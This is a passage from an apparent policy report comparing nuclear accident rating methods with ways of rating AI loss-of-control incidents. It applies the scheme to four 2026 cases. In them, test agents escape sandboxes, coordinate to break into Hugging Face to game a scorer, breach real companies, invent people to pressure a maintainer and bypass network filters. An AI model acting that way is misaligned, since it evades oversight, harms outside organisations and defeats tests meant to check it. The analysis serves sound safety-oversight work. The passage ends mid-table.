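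Developers could measure control more directly. Their records might show how long overseers took to stop a system after first trying, how many copies kept running, and whether anyone regained the ability to direct it. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages: containing the harm, restoring control, repairing the technical damage, and repairing the damage to society. A scale could rate an event by how many of these stages people completed and how quickly. It would still need a starting time, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that loss of control may be a "creeping problem" in which nobody can say when control was lost.

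### A magnitude scale for nuclear accidents

Nuclear experts have had the same dispute about INES. In 2011 David Smythe proposed the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS) as an objective replacement for it in the severest cases. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, give the formula:

M = log₁₀(20R)

Here R is the radioactivity released, in terabecquerels (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel is a trillion becquerels). A release of 5 terabecquerels has a magnitude of 2, because 20 × 5 is 100. A release ten times larger has a magnitude of 3. Smythe chose the factor of 20 to match INES as closely as possible for a set of reference events. Unlike INES, Smythe's scale has no top level and allows fractions. Chernobyl has a magnitude of 8.0 and Fukushima 7.5, so on these figures Chernobyl released about three times as much.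 INES doesn't show this difference because it rates both at Level 7.

Wheatley and colleagues compare INES to the Mercalli scale for earthquakes, which has twelve levels from "not felt" to "total destruction". They say the Richter scale replaced it once instruments could measure an earthquake's energy, and that nuclear safety should make the same change. The comparison supports rating by outcome less than it seems to. Mercalli levels describe an earthquake's effects at a particular place, and seismologists still use them alongside magnitudes because a strong earthquake under a desert may harm nobody. Like magnitude, the amount of radioactivity released measures the size of the source. The harm it does depends on the wind, the population and the speed of the evacuation.

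### How INES levels compare with cost and release

Wheatley and colleagues built their own database to test INES against measured outcomes. They searched published sources in English for accidents at nuclear energy facilities, including mines, fuel plants and transport, that killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of property damage. They found 174 from 1946 to 2014. For each accident, they added up the costs of destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims in 2013 dollars, plus $6 million for each death.

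INES ratings were available for only 72 of the 174 accidents. The IAEA did not publish a historical database of ratings, and coverage ranged from 74 per cent of the Western European accidents to 20 per cent of the North American ones. Smythe's work supplied magnitudes for 33 accidents.

The team then fitted straight lines relating the INES level to the logarithm of the cost and to the NAMS magnitude. The designers of INES intended each level to be ten times as severe as the one below, which would make both lines rise by 1 per level. The line for cost rose by 0.43, so each extra level corresponded to about 2.7 times the cost. Fukushima cost so much that it would need a level of 10.6 to lie on the line. The costs of Level 3 and Level 4 accidents were statistically indistinguishable. The line for releases rose by 1.7, or about fifty times the radioactivity per level, so the team concluded that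 large releases had been rated too low. Ratings also fell more sharply than costs after 1980, which may mean that authorities had begun to underrate accidents.

The table shows six accidents from their data.

| Accident | INES level | NAMS magnitude | Cost in 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | 7 | 7.5 | 166 billion |
| Chernobyl, Ukraine, 1986 | 7 | 8.0 | 32 billion |
| Kyshtym, Russia, 1957 | 6 | 7.3 | 2.4 billion |
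| Three Mile Island, US, 1979 | 5 | 7.9 | 2.8 billion |
| Sellafield, UK, March 1955 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.4 billion |
| Sellafield, UK, July 1955 | 3 | −2.4 | 2.9 billion |

INES ratings don't closely track either cost or magnitude, and those two measures also disagree with each other. Three Mile Island and the Sellafield accident of July 1955 cost almost the same, but their magnitudes imply releases that differ by a factor of about twenty billion. Three Mile Island also has a higher magnitude than Fukushima, which cost sixty times as much. The magnitude formula treats every becquerel equally, so an inert gas that soon disperses counts as much as caesium of the same activity that stays in the soil for decades. INES avoids this problem by converting releases into an equivalent amount of iodine-131.

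These figures show that INES levels are not the even, tenfold steps its designers wanted, and that many serious accidents have no public rating. They do not show that a single measured outcome would rank accidents correctly, because someone would first have to choose whether to measure cost or release. The authors concede that INES does not define its levels in money, so a poor fit with cost does not by itself mean that the raters made an error.

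### Checking, comparing and adding up

Outcomes still have the advantage that people outside the developer can often check them. A hospital can tell whether its records are missing, and an insurer knows what it paid, but usually only the developer knows whether its monitor raised an alarm. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers hold almost all the evidence of danger before any harm occurs and have the least incentive to report it. A rating based on safeguards would always depend on that evidence. However, Gomez and colleagues add that the people who could assess the harm often cannot see the event that caused it. Outsiders can therefore check an outcome best when the harm has an obvious victim and a known cause.

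Outcomes are also easier to compare across developers than counts of failed safeguards. If two of one company's four weak safeguards fail, and another company's single strong safeguard fails, no one can tell from the counts alone which event came closer to disaster. Time without control can be measured in hours at both companies. A company also cannot improve its outcome rating by describing one safeguard as two.

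Costs can also be added up, unlike INES levels, which are ranks. Wheatley and colleagues used costs to estimate that an accident costing at least 20 million dollars happened about once a year worldwide, and to show that the median cost of such an accident fell from 283 million dollars before 1980 to 77 million afterwards. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on critical AI safety incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A reader can make sense of a total number of injuries without knowing which companies were involved. A total number of failed monitors would mean much less, because one company's monitor may be a filter on outgoing messages and another's a team of engineers.

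The nuclear totals also have a serious limit. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 accidents, so the total at the end of 2010 was less than half of what it was four years later. The paper's model of accident costs has such a heavy tail of extreme cases that the average cost is infinite unless a maximum is assumed. In a field like this, the total is a poor measure of the danger until the worst accident has happened. Loss of control of AI may well be such a field, and it has had no catastrophe to include in the total.

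Safeguard counts do depend on judgement, but so do outcome ratings. Two raters counting safeguards could disagree about whether an employee's hurried approval was a real check. Wheatley and colleagues report the common complaint that INES ratings are not objective and can serve as public relations. But their own outcome measure also required a choice: they valued each death at 6 million dollars, from the low end of the values that US agencies use. A fixed threshold can also exclude events that most people would call serious. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below California's thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars.

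Rating by outcome lets people make more of the judgements before an incident than counting safeguards does. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, has separate thresholds for the clients affected (more than 10 per cent, or 100,000), the duration (more than 24 hours), the member states involved (two or more) and the cost (more than 100,000 euros). Lawmakers set these numbers in advance, so two people with the same records should reach the same answer. An AI scale could adopt similar thresholds and add one for hours without control. Rules for counting safeguards could also settle some questions in advance, for instance by requiring each developer to list its oversight layers, but the rater would still have to decide how well each layer had worked during the incident.

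### Events with nothing to measure

A scale that measures only releases cannot rate an event that released nothing. In Smythe's formula, the magnitude falls without limit as R approaches zero and is undefined at zero. The fire at Vandellòs disabled safety systems but released nothing, so NAMS cannot distinguish it from a trivial fault. INES rates it at Level 3, the highest level for an event rated on defence in depth alone. Smythe presumably accepted this gap in NAMS, since the title of his proposal limits it to "severe and catastrophic events".

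The statistical criticism of INES has the same gap. Wheatley and colleagues included an event in their database only if it killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. Their results therefore concern how well INES ranks harmful accidents, and give no reason to abolish its ratings of harmless events, which they did not test. A regulator could accept all of their criticisms, adopt a continuous magnitude for large releases, and still rate harmless events by the safeguards that failed.

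The gap would be wider for AI, because most of the events a loss-of-control scale would have to rate at present are harmless. Measuring lost control instead of harm would narrow it somewhat. If an agent leaves its test environment and an engineer needs twenty minutes to shut it down, raters can record those twenty minutes even if the agent touched nothing. But if a safeguard blocks the agent at its first attempt, they have no time to record, whichever safeguard it was. California's legislators removed harmless escapes and harmless thefts of model weights from their list but kept harmless deception, so even a law based on outcomes covers some events that caused no harm.

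A scale that rated events by outcome where there was one, and by safeguards otherwise, would have to rank the two kinds of event against each other. Its designers would have to decide, for example, whether an agent stopped by its last safeguard ranks above or below one that ran uncontrolled for an hour and did a thousand dollars of damage. Measuring outcomes more precisely would not settle this, because the first event has no outcome to measure. INES settles such questions by convention, capping events rated only on safeguards at Level 3.

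## The case for rating by the estimated probability of an accident

An event in which the last safeguard stopped an agent and one in which an agent ran uncontrolled for an hour have no common unit. Probability could provide one, because a rater can estimate how likely each event was to end in the same accident. The NRC has made such estimates for American reactors since 1979. It also takes part in INES, but it uses calculated probabilities to judge how serious an event or a fault at a plant was.

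### How the precursor programme works

In 1978 a review group advised the NRC to study failures at operating plants to learn more about risk. The accident at Three Mile Island followed a few months later, and a second inquiry gave similar advice. In response, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, in which analysts estimate how close each event came to damaging the reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the programme in detail.

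If an initiator occurred, such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate the probability that core damage would follow, given the initiator and everything that had failed. They assign equipment that worked its usual probability of failing, because it may have worked by luck. If equipment was out of action but no initiator occurred, they estimate how much the probability of core damage rose while the fault lasted. If both calculations apply, they use the higher figure.

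An event is a precursor if the estimated probability of an accident is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* adds a middle category of "important" precursors, starting at 1 in 10,000. The threshold for initiating events is often higher than 1 in a million, so that a routine emergency shutdown in which all the safety equipment works does not count as a precursor. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

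The analysis starts with the reports that plants must send the NRC. A contractor screens out about 85 per cent of them. For an event that needs detailed study, an analyst adapts a computer model of that plant, allows for repairs the crew could have made, and varies the most uncertain assumptions. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor. Over one ten-year period the NRC recorded 138 precursors.

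### A month without diesel generators

The models consist largely of event trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in core damage.

Suppose a reactor has no working diesel generator for a month. If it loses outside power in that time, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core for some hours, until the batteries run out. The crew must restore outside power before then, or within about an hour if the pump fails. The tree below begins with the loss of outside power. Its probabilities are round numbers chosen for illustration.

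| Does the steam-driven pump work? | Does outside power return in time? | Outcome | Probability of this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.95) | Yes (0.90) | Core safe | 0.855 |
| Yes (0.95) | No (0.10) | Core damage | 0.095 |
| No (0.05) | Yes (0.50) | Core safe | 0.025 |
| No (0.05) | No (0.50) | Core damage | 0.025 |

The two damage paths add up to 0.12. If the plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year on average, or about once in 33 years, the probability for the whole month is:

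(0.03 ÷ 12) × 0.12 = 0.0003

That is 3 in 10,000. Strictly, the analyst should subtract the risk the plant would have run with its diesels working, but that risk is too small to change the result.

INES rates the same month without the diesels at Level 3, the highest level for a harmless event, if a loss of outside power is likely at some point in the plant's life. A probability of 3 in 10,000 makes it an important precursor but not a significant one. The probability also depends on how long the diesels are out and how reliable the grid is. If they were out for two days, it would be about 2 in 100,000. If they were out for a month on a weak grid that fails once in ten years, it would be 1 in 1,000, high enough for a significant precursor.

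If outside power had failed during the month and the crew had restored it just in time, the estimated probability of core damage would be 0.12, 400 times as high as in the month when nothing happened. The event would still rate no higher than Level 3 on INES. In a milder real case, the Catawba plant in South Carolina lost outside power in a 1996 storm while one of its two diesel generators could not deliver electricity. The NRC puts the probability of core damage in that event at 0.002.

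### Colours for inspection findings

The NRC uses a related method to grade the faults its inspectors find. Its *Significance Determination Process* (2020) assigns a finding one of four colours according to how much it raised the expected frequency of core damage.

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | The NRC's description of the plant's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Acceptable, with safety objectives fully met |
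| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Acceptable, but outside the normal range of risk |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Still acceptable, but with a significant loss of safety margin |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | An unacceptable loss of safety margin |

A second set of limits, ten times stricter, applies to the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity. The imaginary month without diesels would be rated Red, but in the NRC's view even a Red finding does not mean that the public was at undue risk.

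The colours grade the operator's performance, so a fault gets a colour only if poor work by the operator caused it. The precursor programme has no such condition. Both ratings depend on how long the fault lasted, but inspectors often do not know when it began. If a pump fails a test sixty days after it last passed one, the NRC assumes that it was broken for half that time, or thirty days. An AI developer that finds a monitor switched off, with no record of when it stopped, could use the same rule.

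The two methods also cover different lengths of time. The NRC (2000) explains that a precursor analysis of an initiator estimates the chance of core damage under the conditions when the initiator occurred. The colours reflect a fault's effect over the period it lasted, across all the initiators that might have occurred.

### Three readings of Davis-Besse

In March 2002, a nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio tipped over while workers were repairing it. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in the nozzle and eaten a cavity in the lid, removing the steel that would have held the nozzle upright. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), only a stainless steel lining 9.5 millimetres thick remained there, and it was never meant to bear the load. If the lining had burst,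 the reactor would have lost coolant through the hole.

The plant had emergency systems for such an accident, but later that year its operator found two faults in them. Debris could have clogged the sump that supplies the systems with recirculated water, and it could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. No accident happened and no radioactive material escaped.

| Method | Result | What it covered |
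|---|---|---|
| INES, 2002 | Level 3 | The corroded lid |
| Significance Determination Process | Red, Yellow and White | The lid, the sump and the pumps, each on its own |
| Accident Sequence Precursor programme, 2004 | 6 in 1,000 over one year | All three together |

The NRC's *Summary of Meeting with the NEI on the International Nuclear Event Scale* (2002) gives the INES rating for Davis-Besse. It dates from August, before the operator identified the other two faults, but these could hardly have raised the rating, since the lid alone had already brought it to Level 3, the highest level for an event without consequences. The month without diesels would also be rated Level 3, although on the assumptions above the probability of an accident is only a twentieth of the figure for Davis-Besse.

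The combined probability is much higher than the separate findings suggest. The NRC (2004) found that its two methods gave similar results when analysts assessed the faults one at a time. The faults were worse together because a burst lid would have made the plant depend on the sump and pumps that might have failed. Neither a set of colours nor a simple count of failed safeguards can show this interaction.

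The figure of 6 in 1,000 was a preliminary best estimate. When analysts varied their assumptions one at a time, the result ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. Every value in that range is above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the classification held even though the estimate was uncertain. Davis-Besse is the latest event on the NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors, where its estimate is still 6 in 1,000.

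An earlier judgement of the risk was much worse. In 2001 the NRC asked plants to inspect these nozzles for cracks. Davis-Besse argued that waiting until its next refuelling carried limited risk, and the NRC agreed to the delay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* that the NRC's decision process "lacked credibility". In 2006 the operating company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's safety. The useful estimate came two years after workers had seen the hole, and the earlier judgement had relied on what the operator chose to tell the NRC.

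### Who proposes probabilities for AI

Several groups want developers to estimate the risk of AI systems in a similar way, mainly before an incident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows most directly from nuclear practice. Assessors using its method trace the paths by which a system could cause harm, assign each a likelihood band and a severity band, and record the evidence and assumptions behind their choices. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use verbal ratings instead of numbers.

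Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) attempt numerical estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. For each model, they estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The estimates came from human experts and language models playing the part of experts, both using AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking skill. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

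These numbers depend on judgement far more than the nuclear ones do. A score shows which test problems a system solved, and an expert must then guess what that means for a criminal attacking a real company. The work also concerns people who misuse AI, so it provides little information about a system that acts against its overseers' wishes.

A probability is of little use to a regulator who has not decided how much risk is too much. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that developers should set such limits but should not yet base decisions directly on them, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They would use the limits to choose thresholds for a system's capabilities, which developers can test more easily. None of these works rates an incident after it has happened, and there seems to be no proposal to do for AI what the precursor programme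 does for reactors.

The calculation would be simple. When the small firm's agent tried to delete the payroll records, the permissions and the approval step failed and the monitor stopped it. Suppose that the approval step lets through 1 bad request in 20, the monitor misses 1 attempt in 10, and the administrator acts too late 1 time in 5. Suppose also that these failures are independent, which may well be false for AI. With only the monitor and the administrator left to stop it, the agent had a 1 in 50 chance of deleting the records. If only the permissions had failed, the chance would have been 1 in 1,000. If only the administrator had been left, it would have been 1 in 5.

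A count of failed safeguards puts the three cases in the same order, but it does not show that the second was twenty times as dangerous as the first. It also leaves out the strength of each safeguard, which the estimated probability takes into account.

### What the numbers are worth

Anyone who thinks the monitor would fail more often than 1 time in 10 can substitute 1 in 3 and recalculate the estimate. An INES rater also makes assumptions, for instance about whether a safeguard was adequate, but a single level gives outsiders much less to dispute. Probabilities also let raters compare different kinds of failure and track trends over the years, as the NRC does for precursors.

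The Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade body, asked at the 2002 meeting with the NRC for measurable criteria in INES instead of qualitative ones. But its complaint was about the rules for damaged fuel, and it found the criteria for defence in depth logical, if slow to use.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust nuclear accident probabilities. Wheatley and colleagues report that studies of past accidents have almost always found more of them than the industry's calculations implied. Specialists reply that the method is sound but that analysts often apply it too narrowly, leaving out dangers that come from outside the plant or arise when it operates outside normal conditions. The precursor programme has had similar gaps. The NRC began to include earthquakes in its estimates for all faulty equipment only in 2018, and high winds in 2020. Most of its models still leave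 out fires inside the plant, which analysts must assess separately, even though the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry had an estimated 4 in 10 chance of leading to an accident, higher than any precursor since.

A risk model for AI would probably omit more, because engineers have studied how reactors fail for much longer. The precursor programme also excludes security events, so it offers no tested way to estimate the chance that an intelligent opponent gets past a safeguard, which may be the most important number in the tree for loss of control.

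Developers may be able to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe even though none has happened. Nuclear analysts use the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators to estimate the probability of a core melt, and an AI developer can test a monitor far more often than a plant can test a diesel generator. But it takes a great many tests to support a small probability. If a monitor catches all of 300 staged attempts, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million attempts without a miss, and even then the result holds only if real attempts resemble the staged ones. Some nuclear experts argue that reactors differ too much, and change too much after each accident, for anyone to know their risk. The argument about change would apply more strongly to AI systems, which developers replace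 far more often.

A figure such as 1 in 50 can look like a measurement when it is two guesses multiplied together. Broad bands would help only if the uncertainty fit inside them. At Davis-Besse, the highest estimate was about fifteen times the lowest, and the category stayed the same. If the estimates for an escaped agent ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, they would run from the upper limit of White to well inside Red, and the rater would have to choose the category some other way.

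## Four AI incidents of 2026 rated by the nuclear procedure

Between April and September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, acted on the internet in ways their overseers had not authorised. Four cases are public in enough detail, or nearly enough, to rate by the nuclear procedure. Two involved break-ins at outside organisations, and the other two ended without known harm to anyone outside. No authority has rated them. The levels below are a trial based on the published accounts, and another rater could justify different ones.

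### The rules of the trial

For facilities other than operating reactors, the IAEA uses this table to derive the basic rating from the worst case and the number of safety layers still working.

| Safety layers remaining | Worst case is Level 5 to 7 | Worst case is Level 3 or 4 | Worst case is Level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
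| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To use the table for AI, a rater must first define the accident. In this trial, the accident is an agent acting freely on other people's computers while its overseers cannot readily stop it. Outsiders' defences therefore do not count as layers, just as the hospital's security did not count in the earlier example.

The columns refer to nuclear accidents, and there are no agreed AI equivalents. The trial uses the left-hand column for a catastrophe on the scale described in California's law, the middle column for serious damage to a few organisations, and the right-hand column for damage that the victims can repair within weeks. It first rates every incident in the left-hand column, because the agents were capable hackers with internet access. That choice is hard to prove correct, so the trial also rates each incident in the milder columns.

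A safeguard counts as remaining only if it was in place, could have acted in time and did not depend on another safeguard. Training does not count, for the reasons given earlier. An alarm and the staff who answer it count as one safeguard, since neither can stop an agent without the other.

Developers who test for dangerous abilities often switch off the filters that would block hacking in a public product, to see what the model can do. A filter removed on purpose cannot count as a remaining layer, so it has the same effect in the table as one that failed. A test of a very dangerous system with only three layers would be rated Level 1 before anything went wrong. The table implies that a plant with a hazard that serious should normally have more than three.

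The IAEA's separate rules for operating reactors replace the count of safety layers with a judgement of how well the safety function, such as cooling the core, could work. The IAEA calls this operability, and some of its grades refer to a plant's written operating limits. AI tests seem to have no equivalent, so only the highest and lowest grades can be applied to them. If an initiator occurs and the safety function is inadequate to handle it, the event is rated at least Level 3.

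### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In an August technical report, OpenAI describes how agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, which the test was supposed to prevent. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories.

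OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigation did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the account of which ones failed relies on OpenAI's own statements.

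Three restrictions on the agents failed: the isolated test environment, or sandbox, the network controls meant to keep them offline, and the separation between agents. The network controls and the separation both depended on one internal service, which in nuclear terms points to a common cause failure. OpenAI had switched off the filters it applies to its public products. Its programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour did not cover these evaluations, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

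Staff had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent posting on an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter controls, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. The alarm that led OpenAI to discover the break-in came on 19 July, six days after the worst of it.

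OpenAI could have halted the evaluations at any point in those days, but the people with the authority to do so did not know they had a reason to. A strict count therefore excludes the shutdown as a working layer, leaving zero layers, for which the table gives Level 3. A lenient rater might count the shutdown as one layer, but the rating would still be Level 3. With the milder worst case of serious damage to a few organisations, both counts give Level 2. The reactor rules support Level 3, because agents did try to get out and the means of confining them were inadequate.

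No safeguard at OpenAI ended the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues say activity fell because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators, and because the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. By the time OpenAI got in touch about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had replaced two of them. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July but did not finish shutting down the research model and related models until 23 July. On 29 July it found one more version to shut down.

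The agents' training restrained few of them. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, and over 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they realised that it was out of scope and unethical. A few refused, and according to OpenAI some acted to stop the transfer of private data. A safeguard that works less than one time in ten would not pass the IAEA's test of effectiveness, which supports not counting training as a safeguard.

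The alarm of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained full administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI treats this intrusion as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face and says that it did not affect customer data, so it can serve as a case with no known harm to outsiders. One layer worked, the alarm and the staff who answered it, which makes the incident Level 3 in the table. If a rater also counts the separation between the research cluster and customer data, two layers remained and the level falls to 2. However, that separation may never have been tested, because it is unclear whether any agent tried to cross it.

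OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have given the test another layer of protection. But OpenAI had by then used hindsight to make the monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and the alarm of 27 June shows that staff can receive a warning and still let a run continue.

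The nuclear procedure might have helped most in early July. A rater assessing the compromised internal service on 5 July would have had to ask which layers still worked. The team that had seen agents reach the internet in May could have answered that the network controls did not work. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

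Later reports have added facts but have not changed the rating, which is already at the cap for safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Two days later, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) alleged in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards was larger than the company had disclosed. If he is right, more outsiders were affected, which would matter for a rating by consequence.

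### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. Each model was playing a hacking game in which it had to find information hidden on a fictional network. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other.

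The consequences differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter more of the company's infrastructure.
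- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The isolation that everyone relied on was never in place. Anthropic had deliberately left out the filters and monitoring it uses for public products, and nobody was watching the logs as the tests ran. On a strict count, no barrier against this accident was working, which gives Level 3, or Level 2 if the milder worst case is assumed. The barrier between the test infrastructure and Anthropic's sensitive internal systems did hold, but it guards against a different accident.

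The milder worst case is easier to defend here than at Hugging Face, because Claude used basic techniques and there is no sign that hundreds of agents worked together. But a rater following the IAEA procedure must consider the worst outcome that was physically possible, even if unlikely. Claude got malicious software onto 15 machines in about an hour, and it might have got it onto many more.

The breaches also ended in different ways. The public registry automatically removed the software that Mythos 5 had placed on it. The research model stopped itself. No safeguard appears to have stopped Opus 4.7. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, after finding the first signs of trouble. The two victims it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed the breaches.

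The research model's decision to stop is hard to fit into a scale that ignores training. If such restraint counts as a layer, one of the three breaches had a layer left and the other two had none. The level stays the same because the table puts "one" and "none" in a single row. Before counting restraint as a layer, a rater would want more evidence than one model stopping once, after it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, and sees them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That distinction doesn't affect the rating, since an initiator can have any cause.

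Anthropic's figures can also be used to try the rule for a safeguard that fails while nothing challenges it. Suppose an engineer had noticed the open internet connection before any model used it. Under the reactor rules, a safety function that cannot do its job is rated Level 3 if initiators are expected, Level 2 if they are possible and Level 1 if they are unlikely. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Over the whole series, a rater should have expected several, so the fault would be Level 3. In a batch of 100 runs, the chance of a break-in would have been about 1 in 235, and the same fault might be Level 1. A developer can at least measure this frequency, although the estimate here rests on six runs, four of them in the same test.

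### The British tests

In late July AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, which is software that anyone may inspect and use. The agent invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

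On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. OpenAI adds that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions failed and that there is no evidence that any outside system responded to it.

AISI's sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it, but it doesn't count as a layer here because it protects AISI's own systems and the danger was to people outside. The maintainer doesn't count either, as an outsider. That leaves one oversight layer, the alarm and the staff response, so the incident is Level 3 in the table. If a rater counts the maintainer, two layers remained and the level falls to 2. If the rater also assumes the milder worst case, it falls to 1.

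AISI's own judgement gives some support to a Level 3 rating, though this seems harsh for an event that harmed nobody and is the same rating as the break-in at Hugging Face. The institute concedes that in several cases the attempts came close to succeeding, and that people's vigilance prevented the worst where no technical barrier would reliably have done so. AISI also had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran, so the alarm came too late to stop the attempts of the first three days and helped only against later ones.

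No safeguard broke in this incident, because AISI had decided not to restrict internet access or use the filters. If only safeguards meant to hold during a test counted, as considered earlier, the incident might get Level 0. That rating would hide how little stood between the agents and the public, which is the most important fact about the incident. Counting the safeguards that remained avoids this problem, but it means that a careful tester with few safeguards gets a high level for a design decision.

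The IAEA allows raters to raise a rating for poor procedures. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A rater who considered this an inadequate procedure could raise the lenient rating from Level 2 back to Level 3.

Counting initiators is also difficult. AISI lists 19 actions but says they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and that later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. If each type of failure counts once, there were only a few initiators. Counted by run, the rate was 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12, roughly 1,900 times the rate at Anthropic. But the conditions were very different, and a rate measured in one test is a poor guide to the rate in another. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to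 believe that the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software of its public product.

### The training run of 20 September

Much less is public about the latest case. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Contacting a chatbot counts as an effect on a third party only in a trivial sense.

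One safeguard failed and the shutdown worked, but the rating also depends on what other safeguards were in place. In August OpenAI had described plans for two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work, and for monitors that read a model's reasoning and page staff at any hour. If all of these covered the training run, both network layers must have failed or left a gap, since the agent reached the outside. The monitors and the staff who respond to them would then be the only remaining layer, which gives Level 3. If one other control would also have kept the agent from doing anything worse, two layers remained and the incident is Level 2. If three layers remained, it is Level 1. Only OpenAI has the facts to decide which level applies.

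### How far the levels move

The table shows the results. The strict count includes only layers that clearly worked, and the lenient count also includes the layer named in the third column.

| Incident | Layers left, strict count | Layer a lenient rater might add | Catastrophic worst case: strict / lenient | Milder worst case: strict / lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
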